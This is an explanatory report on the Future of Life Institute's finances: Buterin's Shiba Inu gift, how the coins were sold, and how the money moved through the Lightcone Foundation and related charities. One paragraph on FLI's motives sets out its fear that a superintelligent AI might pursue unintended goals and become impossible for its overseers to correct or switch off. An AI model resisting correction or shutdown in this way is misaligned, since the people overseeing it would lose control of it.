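# The Future of Life Institute's media and advocacy campaigns and the cryptocurrency gift behind them

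## The institute before 2021 and the terms needed to follow its money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, mainly artificial intelligence, but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It gives research grants, lobbies governments, publishes open letters, and makes or pays for films, podcasts, contests and advertising. Until 2021 its budget was modest. In May of that year Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, which FLI valued in its accounts at about $665 million. Buterin is still FLI's largest donor by far.

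### Founders and aims

Five people founded FLI in 2014, and all five still sit on its board. They are Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Meia Chita-Tegmark, who has been a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's staff page, *Our people*, lists Tegmark as founder and chair, Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Chita-Tegmark as board secretary. Tegmark was president for the first decade, so older documents give him that title.

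The institute held its launch at MIT in May 2014. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn also helped to found, reported on it in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel that included Tallinn, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They discussed personal genetics, artificial intelligence and how scientists can argue for safe technological progress.

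FLI's mission at the time was "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop optimistic visions of the future. The Future of Life Institute's *Our mission* now states a more directive aim, to "steer" technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. It lists policy advocacy and public outreach first among FLI's activities, followed by research, grantmaking, building new institutions and convening events.

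### Musk's pledge and the first seven years

FLI's first large sum came from Elon Musk. In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists, and many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Musk then committed $10 million to a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, which FLI would administer, according to *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), an announcement published on the robotics site Robohub.

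According to Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that worked with FLI on the first round of applications, FLI planned to give out about $6 million from the pledge in that round. Musk required it to spread the money evenly over three years. This made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund, since they would leave part of the later years' $2 million unused. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would miss out and added $1,186,000 of its own, which paid for more projects and eased the timing problem.

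The 37 winning projects included work on AI systems that learn what people prefer by watching them, on systems that explain their decisions, and on keeping weapons under human control. FLI held back the other $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising (Future of Life Institute, 2015). All of this money was for researchers, whereas Buterin's gift was larger and, according to FLI, unconditional.

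Most of what outsiders know about FLI's early finances comes from its Form 990s, the yearly public returns in which US nonprofits report their income, spending, grants and pay to the Internal Revenue Service. The news organisation ProPublica collects these returns, and the figures below come from its page *Future Of Life Institute*. Net assets are what an organisation owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
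|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2015 | 2.11 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 2016 | 3.29 | 2.71 | 1.16 |
| 2017 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 1.51 |
| 2018 | 2.72 | 2.99 | 1.24 |
| 2019 | 2.38 | 1.28 | 2.35 |
| 2020 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2.36 |

Over the seven years, FLI received about $13.5 million in contributions and spent about $11.1 million. If Musk paid his whole pledge to FLI in that period, he supplied roughly three quarters of its income. By 2020 the budget had shrunk to $469,000, the lowest since the founding year. FLI still had $2.36 million, enough for about five more years at that rate. The 2021 gift, at its book value, was about sixty times everything FLI had spent until then.

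The returns show no pay for officers and no other salaries through 2020. That fits Open Philanthropy's description of FLI in 2015 as an all-volunteer organisation, a model it considered inexpensive but "somewhat risky". As an example of the risk, it noted that no public relations professional had worked on the grant round, though the round drew a fair amount of press. By 2016, however, FLI had a two-person communications staff, which it expected to cost about $150,000 a year. It presumably paid them as contractors, which would explain why the returns show no salaries.

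Those two people ran a news operation on FLI's website. In *Future of Life Institute General Support*, the page for a $100,000 grant made that year, Open Philanthropy called media discussion of AI risk "often unclear and poorly informed" and thought that a dedicated news service might help. It doubted that FLI's output so far was likely to improve press coverage, though it acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. Despite these doubts, it kept funding FLI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists six grants between 2015 and 2020, totaling $1.9 million. Open Philanthropy intended the last grant, of $176,000, to fund the production of educational materials on risks from advanced AI.

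FLI's media work began before Buterin's Shiba Inu gift, so the gift did not pay for its early projects. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* lists the start of the podcast in 2015, a video at the United Nations during the nuclear ban treaty talks in July 2017, the short film *Slaughterbots* that November, and a short fiction contest that FLI co-hosted in April 2020.

### Why FLI fears AI and why it addresses the public

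The Future of Life Institute (FLI) starts from the premise that people can now destroy all life on Earth and that AI and biotechnology are quickly becoming more powerful. If managed well, technology could cure diseases and perhaps halt climate change. FLI warns on its website that mismanagement could take humanity to "the brink of extinction".

FLI worries about AI more than most technologies because several leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Superintelligence would go further and outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a system might pursue a goal its makers never intended, and if it were more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. FLI does not think anyone has solved this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *2024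 Annual Report* (2026) draws on an expert panel that FLI convened to grade six AI companies. One panellist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that nothing the companies were doing gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". FLI also worries about deliberate misuse and about the power that controlling the strongest systems would give.

Competition makes all of this harder to fix. In the same report, FLI argues that the pursuit of profit pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that voluntary promises are too weak to stop them. If that is right, better research can't remove the danger by itself, because a company in a hurry can ignore the research. Rules are also needed, and FLI looks to governments to set them. In its view, governments have the legitimacy and the means to do so but lack the technical understanding.

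FLI addresses the public because legislators are more likely to act on a danger that voters have heard of and care about. By the same logic, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, FLI took the breadth of the coalition behind the bill as a sign that a similar effort would succeed in time. FLI also addresses a wide audience because it wants people to picture good futures as well as bad ones, to counter what it calls "prevailing defeatism". Some researchers find the long-term risk speculative. Margaret Mitchell, who works on AI ethics, objected that FLI's 2023 open letter on pausing AI development took questionable ideas for granted and ignored harms that were already happening.

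### The legal and financial terms

The 2021 gift came in Shiba Inu, a memecoin named after a breed of dog. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency created around a joke, and its price depends almost entirely on attention and trading. It gives holders no claim on profits, as a share does, and pays no interest, as a bond does, so they depend on finding other people who want to buy it.

The recipient, FLI, has been a 501(c)(3) charity since 2014. The name refers to a section of the US tax code. Donors to these charities can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office.

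US law has stricter rules for private foundations, which typically live on the money of one person, family or company, than for other charities. A charity can stay out of that category by being a supporting organisation, which exists to support one or more other named charities. The Lightcone Foundation has a purpose of this kind. Siviq, a website that republishes charity filings, quotes it as supporting the charitable mission of the Future of Life Foundation (a separate body from FLI), mainly by making grants. FLI also appears to be a supporting organisation, since its audited accounts for 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, place it under section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, which covers such organisations.

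A donor-advised fund also puts an intermediary between a giver and the charity that spends the money. The contributor opens an account at a sponsoring charity and puts in money or other assets, which the sponsor then legally owns. The contributor can recommend where the money should go, and sponsors usually agree, although they don't have to. Gifts made this way are harder to trace than those made through a supporting organisation, which files its own Form 990 showing its assets and grants. A sponsor files one return for all its accounts and need not disclose who advised which grant.

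The word "endowment" causes the most confusion in FLI's case. It ordinarily means a fund that an organisation keeps and invests to pay for its work over many years. Accountants use it more narrowly, for money that the donor has required the organisation to keep. If the donor made no such requirement but the board decides to treat the money as an endowment, it is a board-designated fund. Both kinds of fund can have the same investments and yearly withdrawals for decades, but the board can later choose to spend all of a board-designated fund, while it cannot override a donor's restriction on its own.

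FLI uses the word "endowment" in the looser sense. Its *Finances* page calls Buterin's contribution unconditional and says that part of it "serves as an endowment". The page later uses the more careful phrase "funds functioning as an endowment", the usual accounting term for money that a board has chosen to set aside. That phrase is consistent with FLI's 2025 accounts, which reported no donor-imposed restrictions on any of its net assets at the end of the year.

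### Grants, commissions and productions

FLI pays for media in three ways, which give it different degrees of control. When it makes a grant to someone else's project, the recipient makes the work and normally owns it. FLI influences the work mostly at the start, by choosing whom to fund and on what terms. When it commissions a work, it agrees on a brief and a price with an outside maker, and it can usually ask for changes before accepting the result. When it produces a work, it makes the work itself and releases it under its own name, as it does with its podcast.

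FLI has also received grant money, including $176,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2020, and was the producer of any educational materials that came out of that grant. The categories can also overlap within one project. If an organisation produces a film but hires a studio to shoot it, the film is a production for the organisation and a commission for the studio. In such cases it helps to ask who chose the message and who approved the final cut.

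The accounts show only roughly how much FLI spends on media through grants, commissions and its own productions. Of the $46.2 million that FLI spent in 2025, $26.7 million went to grants to charitable organisations, $6.5 million to contracts and professional fees, and $5.8 million to media and outreach. The grants figure covers charities of every kind, including research groups with no connection to media, and leaves out any money for a video maker who isn't a charity. That money may be counted under "contracts and awards", an item of about $2.0 million within the contracts figure, or under marketing. When FLI's own employees make an episode of the podcast, their pay is counted in the $5.0 million that FLI spent on personnel.

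## The Shiba Inu gift and how the tokens were turned into cash

An anonymous developer known as Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in August 2020 and sent half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes Ryoshi's reason from a "woofpaper", a jokey version of the white papers in which crypto developers set out their plans: "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi wrote that Shiba Inu would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not "rug us", meaning sell his coins and crash the price.

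Buterin had not asked for the coins. He gave his account in a March 2026 post on X, which Malwa (2026) summarised in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*. He said the creators wanted to advertise that "Vitalik owns half our supply" and become the next Dogecoin, then the best-known memecoin. Giving him the coins probably also supported the price by effectively taking half the supply off the market, since he did not need the money and few people expected him to sell.

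Buterin held about 500 trillion of the quadrillion coins. By the second week of May 2021, 50 trillion coins had a market value of about $1 billion, so his holding was worth about $10 billion on paper. He thought it was a bubble and wanted to get rid of the coins before it burst.

To do that he needed his private key, the secret number that authorises payments from a crypto wallet. He had split it into two 78-digit numbers so that a thief who found only one could not use it. One was on paper in his backpack. The other was in a closet in Canada, so he had to phone his stepmother and ask her to read it out.

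### The gifts of May 2021

Buterin sold what he could for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and gave $50 million to GiveWell, a nonprofit that directs donations mainly to global health charities. He also sent smaller amounts of ether to other organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI.

On 12 May he sent more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other memecoins and 500 ether, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund (CryptoRelief). The memecoins were worth an estimated $1.2 billion. CryptoRelief, a grassroots fund that had donated $1.4 million of medical supplies since late April, now had to work out how to sell a large share of a memecoin's supply.

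The price of Shiba Inu fell 33% after the donation, erasing nearly $4 billion of the coin's market value. Two other memecoins in the gift, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell 44% and 57%. Some of this was a general slide in crypto prices, since ether also lost 10% within a day, but most of it was probably because holders realised that Buterin was willing to part with his coins. Some of them attacked him online, while others praised him. The coin's official Twitter account said that he had given Shiba Inu "invaluable legitimacy".

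A few days later, Buterin destroyed about 410 trillion of his remaining coins, roughly 90%, by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. In a note attached to the transaction, he promised the rest to a charity he had not yet chosen, which would work to prevent large-scale loss of life, as CryptoRelief did, but with a longer-term focus.

FLI fits that description, and the remaining tenth, about 45 trillion coins, was close to CryptoRelief's share. This would explain why Buterin's 2026 post describes the two gifts as halves of what he had left. FLI had shown him a roadmap that covered all the major existential risks and what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives" (epistemics concerns how people come to know what is true). CryptoRelief later spent part of its half on medical infrastructure in India and another part on supporting Balvi, Buterin's own research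 initiative.

Press estimates put CryptoRelief's half at $1.2 billion, while FLI recorded about $666 million for its own. The halves could still have been about equal, because the $1.2 billion included other memecoins and the price of Shiba Inu kept moving. FLI's figure for its 45 trillion coins works out at about $15 per million, but CryptoRelief's coins were still worth roughly $20 per million the day after the gift. FLI therefore probably valued its share slightly later, after the price had fallen further.

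### Market depth and Buterin's low estimate

The market price of a coin is only the price of the latest trade, and a large seller soon runs out of people willing to pay it. Market depth is how much of an asset someone can sell before their sales push the price down sharply. Suppose a person owns 1,000 coins, the latest trade was at $1, and four buyers are waiting.

| Offer per coin | Coins wanted | Seller receives | Running total |
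|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| $0.80 | 100 | $80 | $180 |
| $0.50 | 100 | $50 | $230 |
| $0.20 | 100 | $20 | $250 |

The holding was worth $1,000 on paper. An owner who sells at once gets $250 for 400 coins and cannot sell the other 600 because no buyers are left. If one new buyer comes each week and takes 100 coins at $1, an owner who sells gradually gets the full $1,000 in ten weeks, but interest in a memecoin may not last that long.

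Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the market was too thin to absorb CryptoRelief's 50 trillion coins. He said the fund would probably get much less than the headline value and should sell slowly to avoid a panic.

Buterin was far more pessimistic, expecting FLI to cash out between $10 million and $25 million, or about 1.5% to 4% of the value that FLI recorded. This was a reasonable guess at the time. The price had dropped by a third on the news of one gift, before the recipient could have sold much of it. Two charities would each be selling nearly 5% of all the coins ever created.

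By Buterin's account, FLI raised roughly $500 million, at least twenty times what he expected, and CryptoRelief raised about as much. Demand for the coin was much larger and lasted much longer than he had thought. He may also have helped by destroying most of his own coins, since buyers no longer had to worry that he would sell another 400 trillion.

By November 2021, the price of Shiba Inu had risen far above its mid-May level. That month, Fortune (2021) reported that a single owner had moved $2.78 billion of the coins in four transactions, having apparently bought them about a year earlier for very little. FLI seems to have missed most of this rise. It reported a loss on its asset sales for 2021, but would probably have reported a large gain if it had sold most of its coins that autumn.

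### How FLI sold the coins

How FLI sold the tokens, and through whom, is not public. Its tax return gives totals for the year but no dates, prices or buyers. Intellispect, a website that reproduces figures from charities' returns, lists $78,046 that FLI paid for investment management in 2021 and about $1.5 million for miscellaneous services, but neither entry names a broker. If a trading firm bought the tokens from FLI at a discount and resold them, its profit would not appear as a fee.

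CryptoRelief, which had the same problem at the same time, was more open about its options. Ketan Surana, a director of the exchange Coinsbit India, said the fund could sell its coins in parts or all at once on exchanges such as Binance, or give them directly to suppliers willing to accept them. The fund said it had professionals working to get the best result. It was also looking for a way to use the money without harming the coin's small investors.

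FLI had the same reason for concern about small investors. All the money either charity raised came from people who bought the coins, and those who bought near the peak later lost most of their money. Many of the buyers probably didn't know they were buying from a charity. Both Buterin and FLI have thanked the "Shiba Inu community" for the funds.

### What the competing figures measure

Published figures for the gift range from $500 million to $670 million, mostly because they measure different things.

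| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $665.9 million | FLI's 2021 tax return | Value of non-cash gifts when FLI received them |
| $670.5 million | FLI's 2021 tax return | All contributions that year, including cash |
| $123.6 million | FLI's 2021 tax return | Net loss on assets sold during the year |
| $549.5 million | FLI's 2021 tax return | Total revenue after subtracting that loss |
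| About $500 million | Buterin's 2026 post | Cash that FLI raised from the coins |

The non-cash gifts were valued at $665,882,523, often shortened to $665.8 million. US accounting rules require charities to record donated assets at fair value. For an actively traded asset, this normally means the market price multiplied by the quantity, with no discount for the difficulty of selling so much at once. A charity would therefore record the 1,000 coins in the example above at $1,000, even if it could raise only $250 by selling them that day.

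The $670.5 million simply adds about $4.6 million that FLI received in cash.

The $123.6 million loss arose because FLI had recorded the coins at a high value and then sold them for less. It had to book the difference as a loss even though the coins had cost it nothing. The figure covers all the assets FLI sold in 2021, so it may also include gains or losses on investments bought with the proceeds. ProPublica lists revenue of $549.5 million, which is $670.5 million of contributions plus $2.6 million of investment income, minus the loss.

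These figures allow an estimate of how much cash FLI got for its coins. If the whole loss came from the donated coins and FLI had sold them all by the end of December, it received about $542 million. But it may not have sold them all. At the end of the year, FLI had $123.9 million in "other assets", a category separate from its cash and securities that could include cryptocurrency. If all of that was unsold coins, FLI had received about $418 million by then.

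Buterin's figure of $500 million falls between the two, so it is plausible. But he is the only source for it, as FLI did not immediately reply when CoinDesk, the crypto news site that published Malwa's article, asked about the amount. FLI got rid of nearly all its remaining cryptocurrency during the following year. A financial statement it filed with the German parliament's lobby register shows $28,400 of digital assets at the end of 2022.

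### How the public learned of the gift

Transfers on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knew which addresses belonged to Buterin and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have followed the coins from the start. Everyone else first learned of the gift in mid-2021, when FLI announced a $25 million, multi-year grants programme to reduce existential risk. FLI credited "the generosity of cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin and the Shiba Inu community". Gilgallon (2021) repeated the news in the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, published on 2 July.

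The $25 million was less than 4% of the value that FLI would report for 2021, but readers could easily have mistaken it for the size of the gift. It happened to match the top of the range that Buterin had expected. FLI also named fellowships after him, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers working on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent it. When FLI announced the first fellows in July 2022, CoinDesk (2022) quoted Buterin thanking the Shiba Inu community, "whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible".

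The full amount appeared in FLI's Form 990 for 2021, which reported $665.9 million in non-cash gifts. US law lets public charities withhold donors' names from the public copy of the return, so a reader would have had to connect the figure with the earlier announcement to work out who the donor was.

In 2023, FLI reported €603 million in the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. This looks like the $665.8 million valuation of the gift converted to euros. The two figures imply an exchange rate of about $1.10 to the euro, but the rate in May 2021 was about $1.21, so FLI probably used a later rate. InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups, cites the register entry in its profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* and values the gift at $665.8 million.

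The gift got much wider attention in March 2024, when Brendan Bordelon reported on it for Politico in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. This was nearly three years after Buterin sent the coins and a year after FLI's open letter on pausing AI development made international headlines.

FLI named the donor within weeks of the gift and reported the amount in its tax return, but it did little to connect the two facts for the public. On its finances page, FLI now calls the gift "widely-reported" but still gives no amount and refers readers to the EU register for details of its funding. The estimate of how much cash the coins brought in came later, in Buterin's March 2026 post, which he wrote mainly to object to FLI's turn towards political campaigning.

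## Where the money is held and how it reaches the campaigns

At the end of 2021, FLI had net assets of $537.1 million, nearly all of it from the Shiba Inu coins. A year later it had $11.6 million, and at the end of 2025 it had $4.3 million. FLI had lost part of the money on investments and given most of the rest to other charities. FLI set up one of these charities, the Lightcone Foundation, in 2022, and the foundation now pays for nearly everything FLI does.

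### How $537 million became $12 million in a year

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* account for the change during 2022.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537.1 |
| Donations | +0.02 |
| Dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Losses on investments | −150.8 |
| Grants to other charities | −372.7 |
| FLI's own programmes | −5.1 |
| Management and general costs | −1.2 |
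| Net assets at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The investment losses came to 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year. According to ProPublica, FLI lost $90.0 million on assets it sold. The other $60.8 million therefore probably came from a fall in the value of assets FLI kept or gave away.

FLI's 28% loss in 2022 was larger than the fall of about 19% in the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and cryptocurrency may explain the difference. FLI began the year with $335.0 million in securities that did not trade publicly, $78.0 million in cash and savings, and $123.9 million in the "other assets" that may have included unsold coins. Ether lost about two thirds of its value that year. If all of the "other assets" were cryptocurrency and fell as much as ether, FLI lost about $83 million on them. The remaining $68 million would be a loss of about 20% on its securities, close to that of the stock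 market.

The grants were much larger than the losses. In 2022, FLI gave away about 59 times as much as it spent on its own programmes and administration.

### Who received the $372.7 million

A charity that files a Form 990 lists its larger US grant recipients in an attachment called Schedule I. Several websites republish these lists, but their dates can mislead. Kindora, a site for charities looking for funders, dates FLI's grant of $162,587,667 to the Lightcone Foundation to 2025. FLI had $6.3 million in total assets at the start of that year, so it could not have made the grant then. Lightcone's return, which Siviq reproduces, records the same amount as income in 2022.

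Kindora seems to have put three years of grants under a single date. It gives FLI's "annual giving" as $207.1 million, which is the sum of the US grants FLI made in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grantable, a similar site, counts five grants in 2022, four in 2023 and 12 in 2024. We can use these counts and the yearly totals to work out which grants belong to 2022.

| Recipient in 2022 | $ million | Stated purpose |
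|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.6 | To establish the foundation |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.0 | To establish and fund the foundation |
| Improve the News Foundation | 3.0 | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | 1.1 | To launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project |
| Good Ventures Foundation | 0.2 | To support an AI fellowship programme |
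| No recipient named | 180.9 | None given |

The Wise Ancestors grant supports this dating, because the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists it at the same amount, $1,113,685.

The $180.9 million with no named recipient is almost half of the total. A large foreign grant in 2022 could explain the gap, because Schedule I covers only US recipients and charities report foreign grants on another schedule, by region and without names. For FLI's 2024 return, for example, Siviq shows 12 named US grants and about $1 million in foreign grants with no named recipients.

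Future of Life Institute Europe, an organisation in Geneva, is a plausible recipient of the money. This is an inference from Lightcone's 2022 return, which lists it as a related organisation and gives its main activity as grantmaking.

FLI spokesperson Ben Cumming said the organization had moved the "vast majority" of the money into a donor-advised fund and into nonprofits that mainly manage assets (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). He called this a routine arrangement for nonprofits with large resources.

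The donor-advised fund appears to be at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds in California. FLI gave the foundation $10 million in 2021, and Lightcone gave it another $10 million in 2022. According to its return, Lightcone set up a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. Kindora lists two more gifts from Lightcone, totaling $10.75 million, which appear to date from 2023 and 2024. If all four gifts went into donor-advised funds, those funds received about $31 million. That is a small part of what left FLI, so most of the "vast majority" must have gone to the asset-managing nonprofits, unless the untraced $180.9 million also went into a donor-advised fund.

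Even a small donor-advised fund makes FLI's spending harder to follow. FLI's 2022 report lists "amounts recommended" of $1 million for the Foresight Institute, $450,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, and $170,000 for Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises the entertainment industry on storylines. None of these appears among FLI's named grants for 2022, so the Silicon Valley Community Foundation may have paid them on FLI's advice. The word "recommended" doesn't prove this, because FLI also used it for the Wise Ancestors grant, which it paid directly.

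### The Lightcone Foundation and the other related charities

The Lightcone Foundation is a Nevada charity with no employees, according to its 2022 return. Its board that year consisted of Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who are four of FLI's five board members. The foundation is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs the online forum LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure's only voting board member in 2024 was Oliver Habryka, according to a filing reproduced by Siviq.

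Of Lightcone's first $162.6 million, $112.6 million came as publicly traded securities that FLI transferred without selling. Lightcone finished the year with $147.7 million, after giving $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and seeing a small fall in the value of its investments. Of that, $129.5 million was in publicly traded securities, and most of the rest was in hedge funds and shares of private companies.

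Formally, Lightcone exists to support the Future of Life Foundation. FLI's 2024 tax return also names the foundation as the charity that FLI supports, though the foundation is much smaller than either of them. The foundation received $25 million from FLI in 2022, and Cause IQ, another site that publishes charities' tax data, shows almost no other income for it that year. According to Bordelon, it plans to start three to five new organisations a year.

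The reason is probably tax law. A charity usually avoids being classed as a private foundation by showing broad public support, and the test disregards most of a very large gift from one person. Buterin's gift would have made the test very hard for FLI to pass, but supporting organisations don't have to pass it. As supporting organisations, FLI and Lightcone avoid both the heavy taxes that private foundations pay if they lobby and the rule that private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. Lightcone can therefore spend as quickly or as slowly as its board likes.

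Other charities belong to the same group. Lightcone's 2022 return lists the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation, the Civil Liberties Foundation and the Social AI Research Institute as related organisations. According to the 2025 accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its executive director, Aguirre, also sits on the boards of Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. Some of these charities share costs. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, mainly for staff and other costs FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting fees.

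### How the money returns to FLI

FLI did not need much from Lightcone at first. It started 2023 with $11.4 million in investments and sold most of them to pay for that year's work. It gave Lightcone another $6.5 million during the year and received $4.25 million from it. By December FLI had $1.2 million left.

Since then FLI has depended on Lightcone.

| Year | Lightcone's grants to FLI ($ million) | All other donations to FLI ($ million) |
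|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.25 | 0.62 |
| 2024 | 21.05 | 0.09 |
| 2025 | 45.20 | 0.04 |

In 2023 and 2024, Lightcone gave FLI investments rather than cash. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* record donated investments of $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024, the same amounts that Kindora lists as grants from Lightcone. FLI then sold investments as it needed money for salaries, grants and advertising. Lightcone appears to have switched to cash in 2025, since FLI's accounts for that year show no donated investments.

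Lightcone supplied $45.2 million, or 99%, of FLI's income in 2025. FLI spent slightly more than it received and ended the year with $2.9 million in cash, enough for about three weeks of spending at that year's rate. A reserve this small is less dangerous for FLI than it would be for an ordinary charity, as long as Lightcone keeps funding it.

Some of the money also reaches media work without passing through FLI's accounts. Lightcone, for instance, has made its own grants to the Improve the News Foundation. The donor-advised fund can pay any charity its sponsor approves.

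### Whether this is an endowment

Buterin's gift came without conditions, so it is not an endowment in the strict sense. FLI's 2021 tax return shows no donor restrictions on any of the money. That return is the best evidence because FLI still had nearly all of the gift at the end of the year.

Lightcone's 2022 return classes all $147.7 million of its net assets as restricted by the donor, which was FLI. A donor restriction can limit what a charity spends money on without requiring it to keep the money. This one probably limits Lightcone to supporting the Future of Life Foundation's mission, which FLI and Lightcone describe as the same as their own.

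The tax returns also offer little evidence of a board-designated endowment. On Form 990, charities report whether they hold, directly or through a related organisation, donor-restricted endowments or "quasi-endowments", another name for board-designated funds. Lightcone answered no for 2022, and FLI answered no for 2024. Yet FLI states on its finances page that it covered the gap between its 2024 spending and $85,000 in outside donations "out of our endowment". Lightcone gave FLI $21.05 million that year, so FLI evidently uses "endowment" to mean the money it placed with Lightcone.

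The looser, everyday meaning of "endowment" fits better, because Lightcone keeps the money invested and uses it to pay for FLI's work. But at the current pace of spending, the money is better described as a reserve that FLI and Lightcone are spending down. Many endowments pay out 4% or 5% of their value each year so that they can last indefinitely. Lightcone's latest reported assets appear to be $174.4 million, so a 5% payout would be about $8.7 million a year. Lightcone gave FLI more than five times that amount in 2025.

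### Yearly budgets and the share for media

In the table below, income means donations, dividends and interest, but not investment gains or losses. The 2021 figure includes the coins at their original book value.

| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Grants to charities ($ million) | Media spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No figure | No figure |
| 2021 | 673.1 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 0.2 |
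| 2022 | 4.4 | 379.0 | 372.7 | About 0.7 |
| 2023 | 5.1 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 5.8 |

The media figures cover slightly different categories. The 2021 figure is advertising and promotion spending, which Intellispect took from FLI's tax return. For 2022, FLI's annual report put media and outreach at 15% of the $4.4 million it spent on its own activities. The 2022 estimate is the least certain because FLI's accounts give $6.3 million for those activities and administration combined. The last three figures are marketing and communications spending from FLI's accounts.

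Three sources give almost the same figure for FLI's media spending in 2024, each under a different name. The audited accounts list $1.86 million for marketing and communication, and the tax return lists the same sum as advertising. FLI's website puts media and outreach at 11% of $17 million, or about $1.87 million.

Media spending tripled in 2025, but its share of FLI's total spending rose only from 11% to 13% because grants grew even faster. Media's share of FLI's spending on its own work, which excludes grants, rose from 13% in 2023 to 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

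These figures understate what FLI spends on reaching the public. The programme breakdown in the 2024 return lists $3.9 million for "education and outreach activities via website(s) and media creation", which is more than twice the advertising figure and 23% of FLI's total spending. This amount probably includes the pay of staff who write, edit and deal with the press. FLI counts op-eds, press commentary, talks and podcast appearances as outreach, and most of their cost is staff time. FLI's director of communications alone earned $201,500 in 2024.

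FLI pays outside firms to do part of the work. It paid Bryson Gillette $1.1 million for communications services in 2024 and Worldview Studio $425,750 for design and multimedia production. The tax return doesn't show how much of that money counts as advertising and how much as consulting or other professional fees. It also records about $975,000 of communications work outside the US, mostly in Europe.

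Even the $3.9 million leaves out grants to media organisations, which FLI reports with its other grants. Prize money can be equally hard to find. FLI's 2022 report listed awards and prizes separately, at 11% of spending on its own activities, but the later accounts combine awards with contracts. FLI has also moved money between categories after first reporting it. An early version of its 2023 accounts showed $9.86 million in grants to charities, while the audited version showed $9.20 million and listed the difference of about $658,000 under "contracts and awards".

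### How long the money will last

Any estimate depends mostly on Lightcone's assets, and the best figure for them appears to be $174.4 million. Kindora's profile of Lightcone gives four unlabeled totals: $46 million, $174.4 million, $9.7 million and $34.1 million. Kindora's FLI profile lists annual giving, total assets, revenue and expenses in that order, so the second total is Lightcone's assets if the order is the same. That figure is probably from the end of 2024, because the grants on Lightcone's profile include the $21.05 million that FLI received that year.

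Lightcone had more money than at the end of 2022, even though it had given away about $46 million in two years. Investment gains of about $66 million, together with the extra $6.5 million from FLI, would explain the increase. A portfolio made up mostly of shares could have earned that much, since share prices rose strongly in 2023 and 2024, but Lightcone may also have received other donations.

The estimates below start from $174.4 million at the beginning of 2025 and assume that Lightcone keeps giving FLI $45.2 million a year. Two of them also include Lightcone's grants to other charities, which averaged about $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024.

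| Assumptions | Years from January 2025 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to FLI only, no investment returns | 3.9 | Late 2028 |
| Grants to FLI and others, no investment returns | 3.1 | Early 2028 |
| Grants to FLI and others, 5% yearly returns | 3.5 | Mid-2028 |
| Grants to FLI only, no investment returns, with the untraced $180.9 million added | 7.9 | Late 2032 |

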